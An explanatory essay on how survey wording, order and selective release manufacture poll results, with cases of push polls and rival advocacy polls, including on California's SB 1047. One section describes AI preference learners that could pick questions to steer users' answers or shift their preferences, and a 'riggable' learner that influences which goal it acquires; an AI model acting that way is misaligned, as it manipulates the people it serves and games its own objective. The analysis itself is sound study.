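# Push polls, leading questions and rigged surveys, and what they show about AI systems that ask people what they want

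## What a survey measures, and three ways to manufacture its result

In a survey, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions to estimate what a larger population thinks, wants or does. Governments, newspapers, companies and political campaigns pay for surveys, and the party that pays (the sponsor) often stands to gain from a particular result. Pollsters have known since at least the 1940s that the wording of a question can change the answers, and some sponsors have used that knowledge to get the figure they wanted. Elicitation means getting people to state a preference or opinion by asking them, whether in a survey, an interview or a conversation with a machine. It is rigged when the questioner arranges the questioning so that the recorded answer serves the questioner's own interest, whatever the respondent thinks. This matters for artificial intelligence because some AI systems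 now question people to find out what they want, then act on the answers.

Every survey result depends on two inferences, one from the sample to the population and one from the recorded answer to what the answer is about. Statisticians understand the first well. If researchers pick 1,000 people at random and about half say yes, then in nineteen such surveys out of twenty the share in the whole population lies within about three percentage points of the sample's. The second inference is harder. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates factual questions from questions of opinion. A worker's hourly pay has a true value, which researchers can in principle check against the employer's records. If they ask the same worker whether it is a good idea for older people to live with their grown children, they have only the worker's answers to go on.

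### How people arrive at an answer

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people have no opinion on most issues at the level of detail that survey questions demand, although most polling assumes that a question records an opinion already there. Part of its evidence came from a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980. On relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

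Their explanation is that people hold a mix of reasons for favouring either side of an issue, many of them in conflict. A question brings some of these to mind, more easily those the person has thought about recently, and the person's answer is an average of them. In a 1987 study, one teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. When interviewers in that study made respondents stop and talk about an issue before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some sign of conflict. The figure is rough because coders had to judge the direction of each remark and disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases.

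Other scholars explain the instability differently. Philip Converse had proposed in 1964 that many respondents have no view at all and pick an option almost at random, out of politeness. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, which vague questions measure badly. This matters because a better question gets closer to stable attitudes if they exist, whereas on Zaller and Feldman's account the question helps determine the opinion. Converse was surely right about some answers. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments that asked about proposed laws few if any respondents could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion anyway, but only 10% or less did when interviewers offered "no opinion" as a choice.

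Even people who do have a view may not take the trouble to find it. According to Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, careful respondents interpret the question, search memory, combine what they find into a judgment, and fit that judgment to one of the options. Tired or bored respondents do each step less thoroughly, or skip the middle two and settle for an answer that seems acceptable. Krosnick calls this satisficing. The form of the question affects which answer they settle for. People tend to choose an early option from a printed list and a late one from a list read aloud by an interviewer. When asked whether they agree or disagree with a statement, they lean towards agreeing whatever it says, which is known as acquiescence. In one experiment that Kalton and Schuman report, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% of a comparable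 group disagreed that social conditions are more to blame. Satisficing is more likely when questions are harder and respondents care less, and a questioner has some control over both.

People also want to look decent and consistent. More people claim to have voted than the official returns can account for, and the traditional explanation is that nonvoters are ashamed to admit it. Krosnick is cautious about this explanation, because attempts to make people comfortable with admitting it did not reduce the false claims. Warning them that memory can confuse one election with another did, so some of the false claims probably come from bad recall. On consistency, Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The share was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia,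 which most favoured. Having just claimed a freedom for their own side, many people evidently found it awkward to refuse it to the other.

### Where a sponsor can intervene

A sponsor who wants a particular result can try to change respondents' minds, change their recorded answers without changing their minds, or change what the public sees.

A push poll tries to change what voters think. It is a persuasion call, made to a large number of voters and presented as a survey, and nobody does much with the answers. A caller might ask ten thousand people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a certain judge if they knew that she had taken bribes. The caller has not quite accused her, but the voter has still heard the accusation. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) treats such calls as telemarketing in disguise. It distinguishes them from message tests,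 which are real surveys, usually of a few hundred voters, that try out campaign arguments, including hostile ones. Honest surveys change people as well. Krosnick notes that pre-election interviews raise interest in politics and draw out promises to vote, which some respondents keep.

A sponsor who wants to change only the recorded answer can alter the wording, the order of the questions or the options. A leading question suggests an answer through its wording or setting. An order effect is a change in the answers to one question caused by the questions before it, as with the communist reporters. The options matter because people seldom give an answer that isn't listed. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they most prefer in a job, and 17.2% chose "chances for advancement" from a printed card. When respondents answered in their own words, 1.8% mentioned promotion, so a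 company selling career training could get a much higher figure by using the card.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, it is hard to separate changing people's answers from changing their minds, because the wording briefly changes what they think. In practice, the difference is how long the change has to last. The sponsor of a push poll needs the suggestion to still influence people when they vote, while the sponsor of a slanted question needs it to last only until the interviewer records the answer.

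The remaining methods do not influence respondents' answers. A sponsor can choose whom to ask, or can use selective release, which means commissioning several polls or questions and publishing only the favorable results. Selective release can mislead through chance alone, even when every interview is genuine. Suppose the public is evenly split and a sponsor pays for ten honest polls of 1,000 people each. Each poll has about a one-in-ten chance of showing 52% or more on the sponsor's side, so the chance that at least one does is about two in three.

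A sponsor can also make up results without interviewing anyone. According to AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass announced in August 2026 that a new poll showed her campaign gaining momentum. The poll put her about 12 points ahead. It came from an unknown company called Median Strategies, which admitted within days that it had made up the numbers. Bass's campaign had not commissioned the poll and seems to have been taken in by it.

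### What a split-ballot experiment can show

Researchers use split-ballot experiments to test whether a question's wording affects the answers. They write two versions, randomly assign each respondent to one, and compare the results. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes a famous early case that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Interviewers asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, while 54% of the second group would forbid them.

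When people are randomly assigned to hear one version or the other, the two groups differ in age, party and everything else only by chance, and the likely size of those differences can be calculated. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six points only one time in twenty. A gap of 21 points is far too large to be a plausible result of chance, so it must come from the change of word.

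Neither figure can be assumed to be the true one, because nothing in the experiment or outside it records how many Americans in 1941 really wanted such speeches stopped. Frankovic mentions two explanations of the gap: "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission, and people without strong opinions may endorse neither verb. On either explanation, the 54% were prepared to support a ban, while the 75% included others who only declined to give their approval. Both figures would then be accurate answers to different questions, and averaging them would not answer either question.

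Kalton and Schuman point out that split ballots on opinion questions test whether two versions agree, but seldom reveal which is better. A large difference is a warning, but finding none is less reassuring than it seems, because both versions may share the same fault. With factual questions, researchers can do better by checking records or by assuming that they know which way people err. In one study, interviewers gave some respondents special instructions and feedback and had them promise to answer accurately. In that group, 38% claimed to have read a newspaper's editorial page the day before, compared with 55% of an ordinary group. The lower figure looks more truthful, but only if we assume that people exaggerate how much they read. Researchers can't check opinions in these ways, and intuition is a poor substitute. For example, Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that when people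 are asked about their jobs, choices from a well-made list are sometimes more valid than answers in their own words, although most people would probably expect the opposite.

This limits what one can accuse a sponsor of. A split ballot can show that another reasonable wording would have given a different result, but not that the published result was false. The fault in a rigged survey is therefore that the sponsor chose the question for the answer it would bring. A sponsor who chose "forbid" because the bill before the legislature used that word has rigged nothing, even if the result is the same.

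Choosing a wording to get a particular result is harder than Rugg's experiment suggests. Frankovic stresses that double-digit gaps between wordings are the exception. In a 1989 experiment on a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it, a gap of one point. A human sponsor has to rely on experience, trial or luck to find a wording that works.

### Questioners that can predict the answer

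A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their answers or choices and then acts on what it has inferred. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), for example, prints the instructions for a language model that questions a user before a second assistant does the user's task. The model must ask one question per turn, make it easy to answer (on a scale from 1 to 5, for instance), and finally write a profile of the user's preferences for the second assistant. Other systems choose each question based on the answers so far, including the one that Tiwari (2026) built and tested on simulated investors in *GUIDE*. Many preference learners also rely on a respondent model, a statistical or learned model that predicts how people will answer a question. For example, the questioner in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With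 Large Language Models* (2025) puts its questions to a simulated user, which answers from a stored profile.

Like pollsters, these systems may question people who have no preference ready. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, and asked them about ten features such as neckline and material. Every participant got stuck on at least one feature and asked for examples or a technical explanation. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers conclude that a good agent should help people construct preferences. That seems right for someone who has never thought about necklines, but it also lets the agent influence the outcome, because it picks the examples. The study also counted any written answer as a preference, so by the same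 standard, the opinions people gave on laws they had never heard of would count as preferences too.

A questioner with no stake in the answer can use a respondent model to work out which question will tell it most, and so waste less of the user's time. If the questioner gains from a particular answer, it can use the same calculation to find the question most likely to produce that answer from each person, even if nobody wrote a biased question on purpose. Such a system might also try to change what the person thinks, as a push poll does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for systems that know each user well, warns that they could gradually shift what users want in commercially or politically valuable directions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that such shifts can also be a by-product, and proposes limiting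 how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences.

The gain can come from the system's design, without any outside sponsor. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider a machine that learns its goal from people while already earning rewards for pursuing it. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, so the machine does better if people's answers point to an easy one. In their example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking will bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child does best to ask the mother. She answers sincerely and the child records her answer correctly, but the child has in effect chosen the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable,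 because the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. In an uninfluenceable process, the goal depends only on facts about the world. If both parents were certain to give the same answer, the child would gain nothing by choosing whom to ask.

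## Push polls: the reported cases and what they prove

*When Push Comes to Poll* (Sabato, 1996) describes how campaigns usually carry out a push poll. A campaign, or a firm working for it, starts with a list of one kind of voter, such as union members or gun owners, and calls as many of them as it can. The caller claims to be conducting a poll and asks which candidate the voter prefers. If the voter names the sponsor's candidate, the caller ends the call and the campaign adds the voter to its list of supporters to remind on election day. If the voter is undecided or names the opponent, the caller reads out accusations against the opponent.

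Push polls usually ask whether you would be "more or less likely to vote for her if you knew" something, which makes the questions hard to call lies. In 2013, before a special election for a seat in Congress, callers from an unknown polling group asked South Carolina voters what they would think of the Democrat, Elizabeth Colbert Busch, if she had done jail time. Ballotpedia's *Push polling* quotes a reporter for *The Atlantic* who pointed out that there were no reports that she had.

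Callers pose as researchers because people who would hang up on a campaign worker will often help a pollster. AAPOR calls this an abuse of the goodwill people feel towards research. It also says the anger these calls cause makes people less willing to take part in real surveys, but it gives no figures.

The calls were cheap and hard to trace. Sabato reports that one operator in the mid-1990s could complete 80 to 100 short calls an hour, and that a quarter of a million calls cost between $112,000 and $325,000. Opponents could see a television advertisement and answer it, but they seldom heard the calls. Mac Hansbrough, whose company sold such calls, listed "lack of spillover" among their advantages. Campaigns also hid their involvement behind party committees, friendly interest groups and invented organisations. Much of the evidence therefore comes from voters' memories, and Sabato warns that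 some of the reports he collected may be inaccurate or exaggerated because nobody taped the calls.

### Telling a push poll from a message test

AAPOR publishes a list of signs that separate push polls from message tests. In *The Truth About Push Polls*, Frankovic adds that push poll callers don't ask about a voter's age, education or party, and sometimes ask for a voter by name.

| | Push poll | Message test |
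|---|---|---|
| Questions | One or a few | More than a few |
| Subject | A single candidate or issue, in uniformly strong terms | Usually several candidates, or both sides of an issue |
| Caller's identity | No name, or a false one | The call centre's real name, though often not the client's |
| Age, education, party | Not asked | Asked, usually near the end |
| Number of voters | Very large, sometimes many thousands | Typically 400 to 1,500 interviews |
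| Selection | No random sample | A random sample of voters |

Most of these differences come from the sponsor's purpose. A sponsor who plans to analyse the answers needs a random sample, needs to know who the respondents are, and gains little precision from interviewing ten thousand people instead of one thousand. If the aim is only to spread an accusation, every extra call helps and every extra question wastes time. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, says that push-poll calls generally last one or two minutes and real interviews five or more. The Center for Public Integrity (2006) summarises an article by two Republican pollsters, who say that real polls last five to forty minutes and have fewer than 1,000 respondents. Sources differ on the maximum sample size for a real poll, but all the figures are far below the scale of a push poll.

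A voter on the phone can check only some of AAPOR's criteria for identifying a push poll. The number of calls and how the voters were chosen matter most, and it usually takes an investigator to find them out. AAPOR says that its criteria hold most of the time but that there will be exceptions.

The list does not treat harsh questions as a deciding sign of a push poll, and some critics think it should. During the 2000 dispute in South Carolina, John McCain's spokesman said that push polling meant presenting distorted claims as fact under cover of a poll, regardless of how many people a campaign called. Saletan (2000), in *Push Me, Poll You*, went further and called the distinction between push polls and message tests a sham. He argued that campaigns pay for message tests to find out which accusations will turn voters away, and then make those accusations on television.

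Saletan is right about the motive, but the two methods differ in whether the opponent can respond. Once a campaign puts a tested accusation into an advertisement, reporters can check it and the other side can reply. Nobody can reply to a push poll that only its targets have heard. A message test does leave its few hundred respondents with whatever they heard, so AAPOR asks whether it contains false or misleading statements, as it does for any other survey.

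### Florida, 1994, and Iowa, 1996

The best-documented calls of the 1990s helped the Democratic governor of Florida, Lawton Chiles, who defeated Jeb Bush in November 1994 by fewer than 65,000 votes, according to Florida Politics. Sabato prints two scripts. In one, callers claimed to speak for the Florida Association of Senior Citizens and said that Bush's running mate had advocated abolishing Social Security. In the other, they claimed to speak for Citizens for Tax Fairness and said that Bush had not paid his state and local taxes. The Chiles campaign could not substantiate either charge.

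Chiles's aides at first denied any part in this. According to the Washington Examiner's *MEDISCARE TACTICS* (1995), an opinion article hostile to Chiles, they kept denying it until a Republican state senator threatened subpoenas. The campaign manager, Jim Krog, then took responsibility, and Chiles apologised in November 1995. Chiles told legislators under oath that he had not been kept informed. The same article reports that Citizens for Tax Fairness did not exist and that the phone company made at least 70,000 calls to older voters in the last three days, and perhaps as many as 684,000.

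There is no serious doubt about the scripts, the false names or who ordered the calls. But neither script contains a question or mentions a survey. The callers delivered a message, thanked the voter and hung up. By AAPOR's definition, these anonymous attacks were not push polls, though Sabato and others have treated them as a leading example.

Before the 1996 Iowa caucuses, supporters of Steve Forbes reported calls attacking him. Some callers said they were conducting a poll and some claimed to come from "National Market Research", while others criticised Forbes and hung up. Forbes blamed Senator Bob Dole, whose campaign denied it. Dole won the caucuses by two points. A newspaper columnist in Illinois then found people who said they had been paid $6 an hour to make calls for Dole. *The Wall Street Journal* found records showing that the Dole campaign had paid more than $1 million to a telemarketing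 firm, Campaign Tel, whose head admitted to a massive negative phone campaign. Interviews and company documents pointed to at least 10,000 calls to Iowa. Two weeks after the caucuses, the Dole campaign admitted the negative calls but said they had mirrored its television commercials.

The sponsor, the payments and the rough scale of the Iowa calls are on record, but the claim that callers posed as pollsters rests on what Forbes's supporters reported. It is quite believable, since the false names had no other obvious purpose. It also matters most here, because posing as a pollster is what distinguishes a push poll from ordinary negative telemarketing.

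Admissions like these are unusual. Of 45 congressional candidates whom Sabato and his colleagues interviewed after the 1994 elections, 34 said that someone had used push polls against them, and only one said that he had used them himself. One is surely too low, and 34 is probably too high because a candidate who hears of a hostile question seldom knows how many voters heard it. Frankovic says that many of the complaints reaching professional bodies concern real polls. Sabato's own examples include a firm that made 400 to 500 calls in each of several Virginia legislative districts in 1993, with questions that a local reporter found highly misleading. By AAPOR's standard for the number of interviews, those calls look like bad message tests rather than push polls.

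### South Carolina, 2000

The most famous accusation came from the 2000 Republican presidential primary. A woman at a McCain rally in South Carolina said a caller had told her 14-year-old son that McCain was "a cheat and a liar and a fraud". She did not know who had called. McCain accused George W. Bush of push polling, and Bush's campaign responded by releasing its telephone scripts.

The polling script was slanted. One question told voters that McCain travelled on the private jets of companies with bills before his committee, and asked whether that made them more or less likely to vote for him. Another described legislation he had backed as the largest tax increase in American history. The Christian Science Monitor's *In-Your-Ear Politics* (2000) explains that the tax was on cigarettes, which the question left out. But Frankovic reports that the interview lasted about 20 minutes and that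 the question about the jets came more than halfway through. The campaign said that its polling firm had completed only 300 interviews.

For *No Clear Signs Back Up McCain's Claims of Bush 'Push Poll'*, Los Angeles Times reporters tried to test that claim by asking McCain's staff for voters who had complained. The staff spoke of hundreds of calls but supplied six names, and the reporters reached three of them. One had heard nothing negative and was tired of calls urging her to support Bush. The other two had heard the questions in the released script. A fourth voter, Suzette Latsko, had described her call to The New Republic for *Ghosts*. It opened with general questions on the campaign and then turned to McCain's tax plan. Her notes also closely matched the script, and when she asked who was calling, the interviewer named Bush's polling firm.

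All of this fits a message test. The weakest part of Bush's defence is the figure of 300, which came only from his campaign and its pollster. McCain's spokesman also had a point that nobody running a push poll would release its script, because an innocent script proves nothing about other calls. Still, McCain's side needed to produce evidence of those other calls, and after five days it had produced very little. *Bush, McCain spar over accusations of unfair polling* reported that Bush's camp made the same accusation in return and that McCain's camp denied it.

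People remember a different story, in which anonymous callers asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support McCain "if you knew he had fathered an illegitimate black child". McCain and his wife had adopted a daughter from Bangladesh. Richard Davis, who managed the campaign, described the calls in a 2004 *Boston Globe* article, which survives as a message-board post, Reg's *Art of the Smear*. He wrote that the callers first asked whom the voter supported and then put the question to McCain's supporters, which is the procedure Sabato describes. But Davis also wrote that the campaign never learned who made the calls, who paid for them or how many there were.

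Two other people have suggested that the number of calls was large. Dick Bennett, a pollster working in the state, told *Vanity Fair* that the push polling "was blanket coverage" and had made it hard for his own firm to poll accurately, according to Ballotpedia. Charles Black, another McCain adviser, told the *Los Angeles Times* (2008) that the campaign had not realised how widespread the attacks were until it was too late. Bennett had no evident stake in the result, so his account is stronger evidence than those of McCain's staff, but he did not say how he knew. The *Los Angeles Times* check of 2000 appeared days before the vote, so it could not have caught a burst of calls at the end.

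A professor at Bob Jones University did spread the rumour, in an email claiming that McCain had fathered children outside marriage, and defended it on CNN. Somebody probably also spread it by telephone. But the calls that would have been a push poll are known only from testimony, with no recording, script, invoice or caller who has come forward. The calls for which a script exists were almost certainly a message test.

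### Connecticut, 2018

A smaller dispute shows how AAPOR's signs work when most of the facts are missing. In September 2018 Toni Boucher, a Republican state senator in Connecticut, claimed that the campaign of her Democratic opponent, Will Haskell, was push polling against her. The Aspetuck News account rests mainly on one Boucher supporter, Michele Tivey, who took a call from a man who said he was conducting a survey. He read her a series of negative statements about Boucher's record on education, taxes, health care and gay rights, and after each he asked whether she was now more concerned about voting for Boucher. At one point he asked whether she had changed her mind yet. Tivey considered many of the statements plainly false. Her phone showed the call had lasted 13 minutes.

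Two of the signs suggest a push poll, since all the questions Tivey described were about one candidate and all were negative. The number of questions suggests otherwise, because a push poll has only one or a few. Three more signs are unknown because nobody reported how many voters received the call, how the caller chose them, or whether he asked for Tivey's age and party. The sponsor is also unknown. Haskell denied any involvement, and a search of his campaign's public filings found no spending on polls, although that would not rule out an outside group.

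The call was probably a message test, and its length is the best evidence. An operator can complete four 13-minute calls an hour, against the 80 to 100 short calls that Sabato describes. Ten thousand calls would take about 2,200 hours at that length, but about 100 to 125 hours if they were short. Frankovic makes the same argument about the Bush script, which nobody would have read to tens of thousands of people at 20 minutes each. The date also fits a message test, since push polls tend to come at the last minute and this call came more than six weeks before the election. If Tivey was right about the false statements, the test was dishonest, and its respondents had good reason to complain even if it wasn't a push poll.

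This reasoning depends on the sponsor having to pay a person to make each call. AAPOR applies the same standard to automated and live calls, but its signs of a push poll would work less well against an automated caller that could hold a conversation. A sponsor with such a caller could afford to question every voter in a district at length and ask for their ages and parties, while still caring only about persuading them. An investigator could then learn nothing from the length of the interview.

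### How many votes could the calls move?

The number of calls matters in AAPOR's test because a few hundred can hardly change a large election. About 4.2 million people voted for governor of Florida in 1994. If a campaign had called 400 of them and changed every vote, it would have changed about 0.01% of the votes. With 100,000 calls, it would have changed 2.4%. An employee of a Texas telemarketing firm told Sabato that his company had made at least 100,000 calls about abortion shortly before the 1994 elections, against Senate candidates in three states.

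Fewer people vote in primaries, so the same number of calls can affect a larger share of voters. In a primary with 500,000 voters, if every call succeeded, 400 calls would move 0.08% of voters and 100,000 would move 20%. In a legislative district where 17,000 people vote, 400 calls would reach the same share of voters as 100,000 did in Florida. AAPOR's upper limit of 1,500 interviews is therefore less reassuring in a small district than in a state.

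For Florida, both the margin and a range for the number of calls are available, so we can roughly estimate how often the calls would have had to work to produce Chiles's lead. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two, so about 32,500 switches would have produced his lead of 65,000. If his campaign made 70,000 calls, nearly half of them would have had to change a vote, which is hard to believe. If it made 684,000, one in twenty-one would have been enough. Some of the people called must have favoured Chiles already, so the rate among Bush's supporters would have had to be higher, perhaps one in ten, which is still a lot for a call lasting under a minute. Chiles's former spokesman, writing for Florida Politics, says only that some believe the calls helped him.

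Losing candidates are usually surer that push polls work. Davis wrote that the smears against McCain had worked, citing his wide loss in South Carolina, but Bush might have won anyway. Several of the Democrats in Sabato's article who blamed push polls for their defeat ran in 1994, a very bad year for Democrats. Other reports suggest that the calls hurt the candidate they were meant to help. In a 1994 race for a House seat in Maine, callers asked voters about a claim that the Republican had defaulted on his student loans, though he had made every required payment. A consultant to the Democrat, John Baldacci, later confirmed that the national party had hired the pollster over the campaign's objections. The consultant thought the calls had damaged Baldacci's reputation for running a clean campaign, and Baldacci won by less than expected. *The Christian Science Monitor* also supposed that such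 calls often backfire, but offered no data.

Researchers could get better evidence by randomly choosing which voters receive a push poll and later comparing how the two groups plan to vote. A panel study, which interviews the same people before and after the calls, would be the next best option. Nobody appears to have published either. Researchers could hardly run the experiment themselves without spreading false accusations, and the campaigns that make the calls have good reason to keep quiet about them.

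Research on ordinary campaigning gives some reason to doubt that push polls have large effects. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, drew on 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact persuaded very few people. Their result may not apply to push polls. Most voters can choose by party in a general election, but not in a primary between two Republicans. Ordinary campaign workers also tend to say whom they work for, so voters know to discount what they hear. And if Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever they have thought about most recently, a call on the last evening should have more effect than the same call a month earlier. That would explain why campaigns make these calls so late, but the idea has not been tested on push polls. So far, the evidence that push polls change votes consists of case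 reports, most of them from people who lost.

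## Advocacy polls: how wording produced opposite majorities

Campaigns usually keep the results of their message tests private. An advocacy poll is also a real survey, but the group paying for it has a stake in an issue and plans to publish the result, often while legislators are deciding on a bill. When groups on both sides publish polls, we can compare the questionnaires and see how each side got its majority.

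Comparing rival advocacy polls gives weaker evidence about wording than a split-ballot experiment does. Rival sponsors usually hire different companies, which recruit different people on different dates and ask them different questions beforehand. The wording also differs in many places at once, so even when the gap can only come from the questionnaire, nobody can tell how much of it a single phrase produced.

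### Perot's "national referendum"

In March 1993 Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire who had won 19 million votes for president the previous November, bought half an hour on NBC for what he called the first national referendum. Its 17 questions covered his proposals, including a balanced-budget amendment and limits on lobbying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perot's New TV Spot May Offer a Look at His Political Plans*, he distributed the questionnaire through advertisements in TV Guide, mailings to media outlets and his own volunteers. He planned to count the answers by congressional district, so that members of Congress would know how many voters agreed with him.

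The questions made it awkward to say no. A hostile opinion article in The Harvard Crimson quoted one: if the government wanted people to pay more taxes, should it provide "leadership by example", since "all sacrifice begins at the top", by cutting the salaries of Congress and the president by 10% and reducing their pensions? Anyone who thought the pensions too generous but the pay cut pointless couldn't say so, and answering no sounded like opposing leadership by example.

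Better questions would not have made the result accurate, because people decided for themselves whether to reply. The Los Angeles Times' *Perot Brings His Twang, Charts, Barbs Back to TV* reported that Perot distributed more than 30 million ballots and that his organisation held events to fill the mail with favourable replies. Suppose the country was evenly split on one of his proposals, and one supporter in ten returned the ballot but only one opponent in a hundred. Perot would then have received 1.65 million ballots, 91% of them in favour. The large number of replies would have made the result look more impressive without making it more accurate. Perot evidently understood this, because he also paid the pollster Gordon Black for two ordinary surveys at about the same time.

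### California's AI safety bill

Sponsors who hire professional pollsters and try to sample voters fairly can still get opposite results. In 2024 the California legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the most advanced AI models to make safety plans against mass damage or casualties. An American Prospect article sympathetic to the bill reported that it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of the industry's best practice.

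The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had the firm Bold Decision question 1,005 likely voters online on 9–12 August. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, got the opposite result. In its 9 July poll of 1,000 Californians, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the questionnaire. AIPI's *Poll* describes another poll on 4–5 August, in which 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

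AIPI finished its second poll four days before the Chamber started its own, and both used online samples of about 1,000 Californians. Their margins of error were about five and three points, far too small to explain a 37-point difference in support. The Chamber polled only likely voters, which might account for a few points. News about a state bill could hardly have moved so many people in four days, so most of the gap must come from the questions.

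In September AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, an opponent of SB 1047. Of the 1,018 likely voters polled, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI, July | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; expose "small startup companies" to fines of tens of millions of dollars | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions" | Require safety protocols and audits; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
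| Supporters' arguments | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Opponents' arguments | "Burdensome" rules would drive away jobs and investment | Red tape would harm innovation, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest | The bill could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI |
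| Order | Opponents only | Supporters first | Opponents first |
| Answers | Four degrees of support and opposition, or neutral | Support, oppose, not sure | Support or oppose (13% gave neither) |
| Support / oppose | 28% / 46% | 59% / 20% | 62% / 25% |

In the question before the one about the bill, the Chamber's pollster told voters that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had about 18 million jobs at the time. He then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important. Many of them would have found it awkward to support a bill that, according to the next question, might drive that industry out of the state.

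The Chamber defended its question by saying that it had used the bill's language and highlighted the penalties. Its claims about a new state body and the possibility of large penalties had some basis in the bill. But the bill would not have applied to small startups, because they could not have spent $100 million on training a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He had an interest in saying so, but he was right about startups.

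Rosenblatt also wrote in his memo that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt jobs and innovation. None of the five questions he published asked about that concern. The question on the bill included that warning, and 46% of respondents opposed the bill after reading it.

AIPI's bias was milder. Its July question gave the two sides similar amounts of space, but it first presented the bill in terms of safety tests and catastrophic harm, and few people object to "appropriate precautions". The opponents' arguments included accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable. The Chamber's question set a low standard for fairness, but a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI's was much fairer.

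The two sponsors also described the new state body differently. The Chamber told respondents that it would "determine how AI models can be developed" and that companies would have to obey "state bureaucrats". Later in its July questionnaire, AIPI asked about creating a Frontier Model Division "to oversee developer compliance with AI safety requirements", and 53% supported it while 13% opposed it. It was the least popular part of the bill that AIPI tested, but a large majority of those with an opinion still supported it.

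The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball shows that a question did not have to be slanted to produce a majority for the bill. The opponents' arguments now came first, and support was still between AIPI's two earlier figures. The order of the arguments therefore probably did not matter much, although other wording had also changed.

But Ball's agreement to the wording proves less than AIPI's headline suggests, because he could speak only for his own objections to the bill, which concerned open-source AI and the concentration of power. The main question left out the Chamber's objections about jobs and fines. The majority also shrank later in the same survey. After respondents had read further arguments, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Another question described who was on each side and why. It named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters,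 and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi among the critics, who warned of stifled innovation. Here 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The questions differ too much to show that anyone changed their mind, but a real campaign would probably have reduced the 62% majority.

It is also unclear how many Californians had a view of the bill before a pollster described it to them. After ten questions about the bill in AIPI's July poll, 38% of respondents were still not sure whether their representatives should vote for it.

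Other supporters of the bill reported even larger majorities. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide supported it. The organisation also cited a poll in which 77% of Californians were in favour, but its press release did not include the wording of either question. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

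### One pollster, two answers on the British press

The California sponsors used different pollsters, so part of the gap could come from how each found its respondents. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to a British case from 2012, in which the company YouGov polled for both sides in the same month. The judge Lord Leveson had held a public inquiry into the press after journalists hacked into people's phones, and the two sides disagreed about whether a new regulator should be set up by law.

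*Leveson* (Kellner, 2012), written by YouGov's president at the time, describes two YouGov polls on press regulation that each favoured the client's position. For the Media Standards Trust, a group critical of letting newspapers regulate themselves, YouGov asked people to choose between "an independent body, established by law" and a body that newspapers would establish themselves. 79% chose the first and 9% the second. For *The Sun*, which wanted newspapers to go on regulating themselves, YouGov offered a choice between a body set up "through law by Parliament, with rules agreed by MPs" and one set up by the industry "through legally binding contracts". This time, 24% chose the body set up by Parliament and 42% chose the industry's.

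YouGov interviewed 1,608 people for *The Sun* and 3,620 for the Trust, about two and a half weeks apart. At those sizes, a difference of 55 points can't be chance. Kellner attributes it to the wording. The Trust's question included "independent" and left out MPs, while *The Sun*'s did the reverse. The alternatives also differed. The industry's option did much better in *The Sun*'s poll partly because "legally binding contracts" sound strict, while a body that newspapers establish themselves sounds like the old system.

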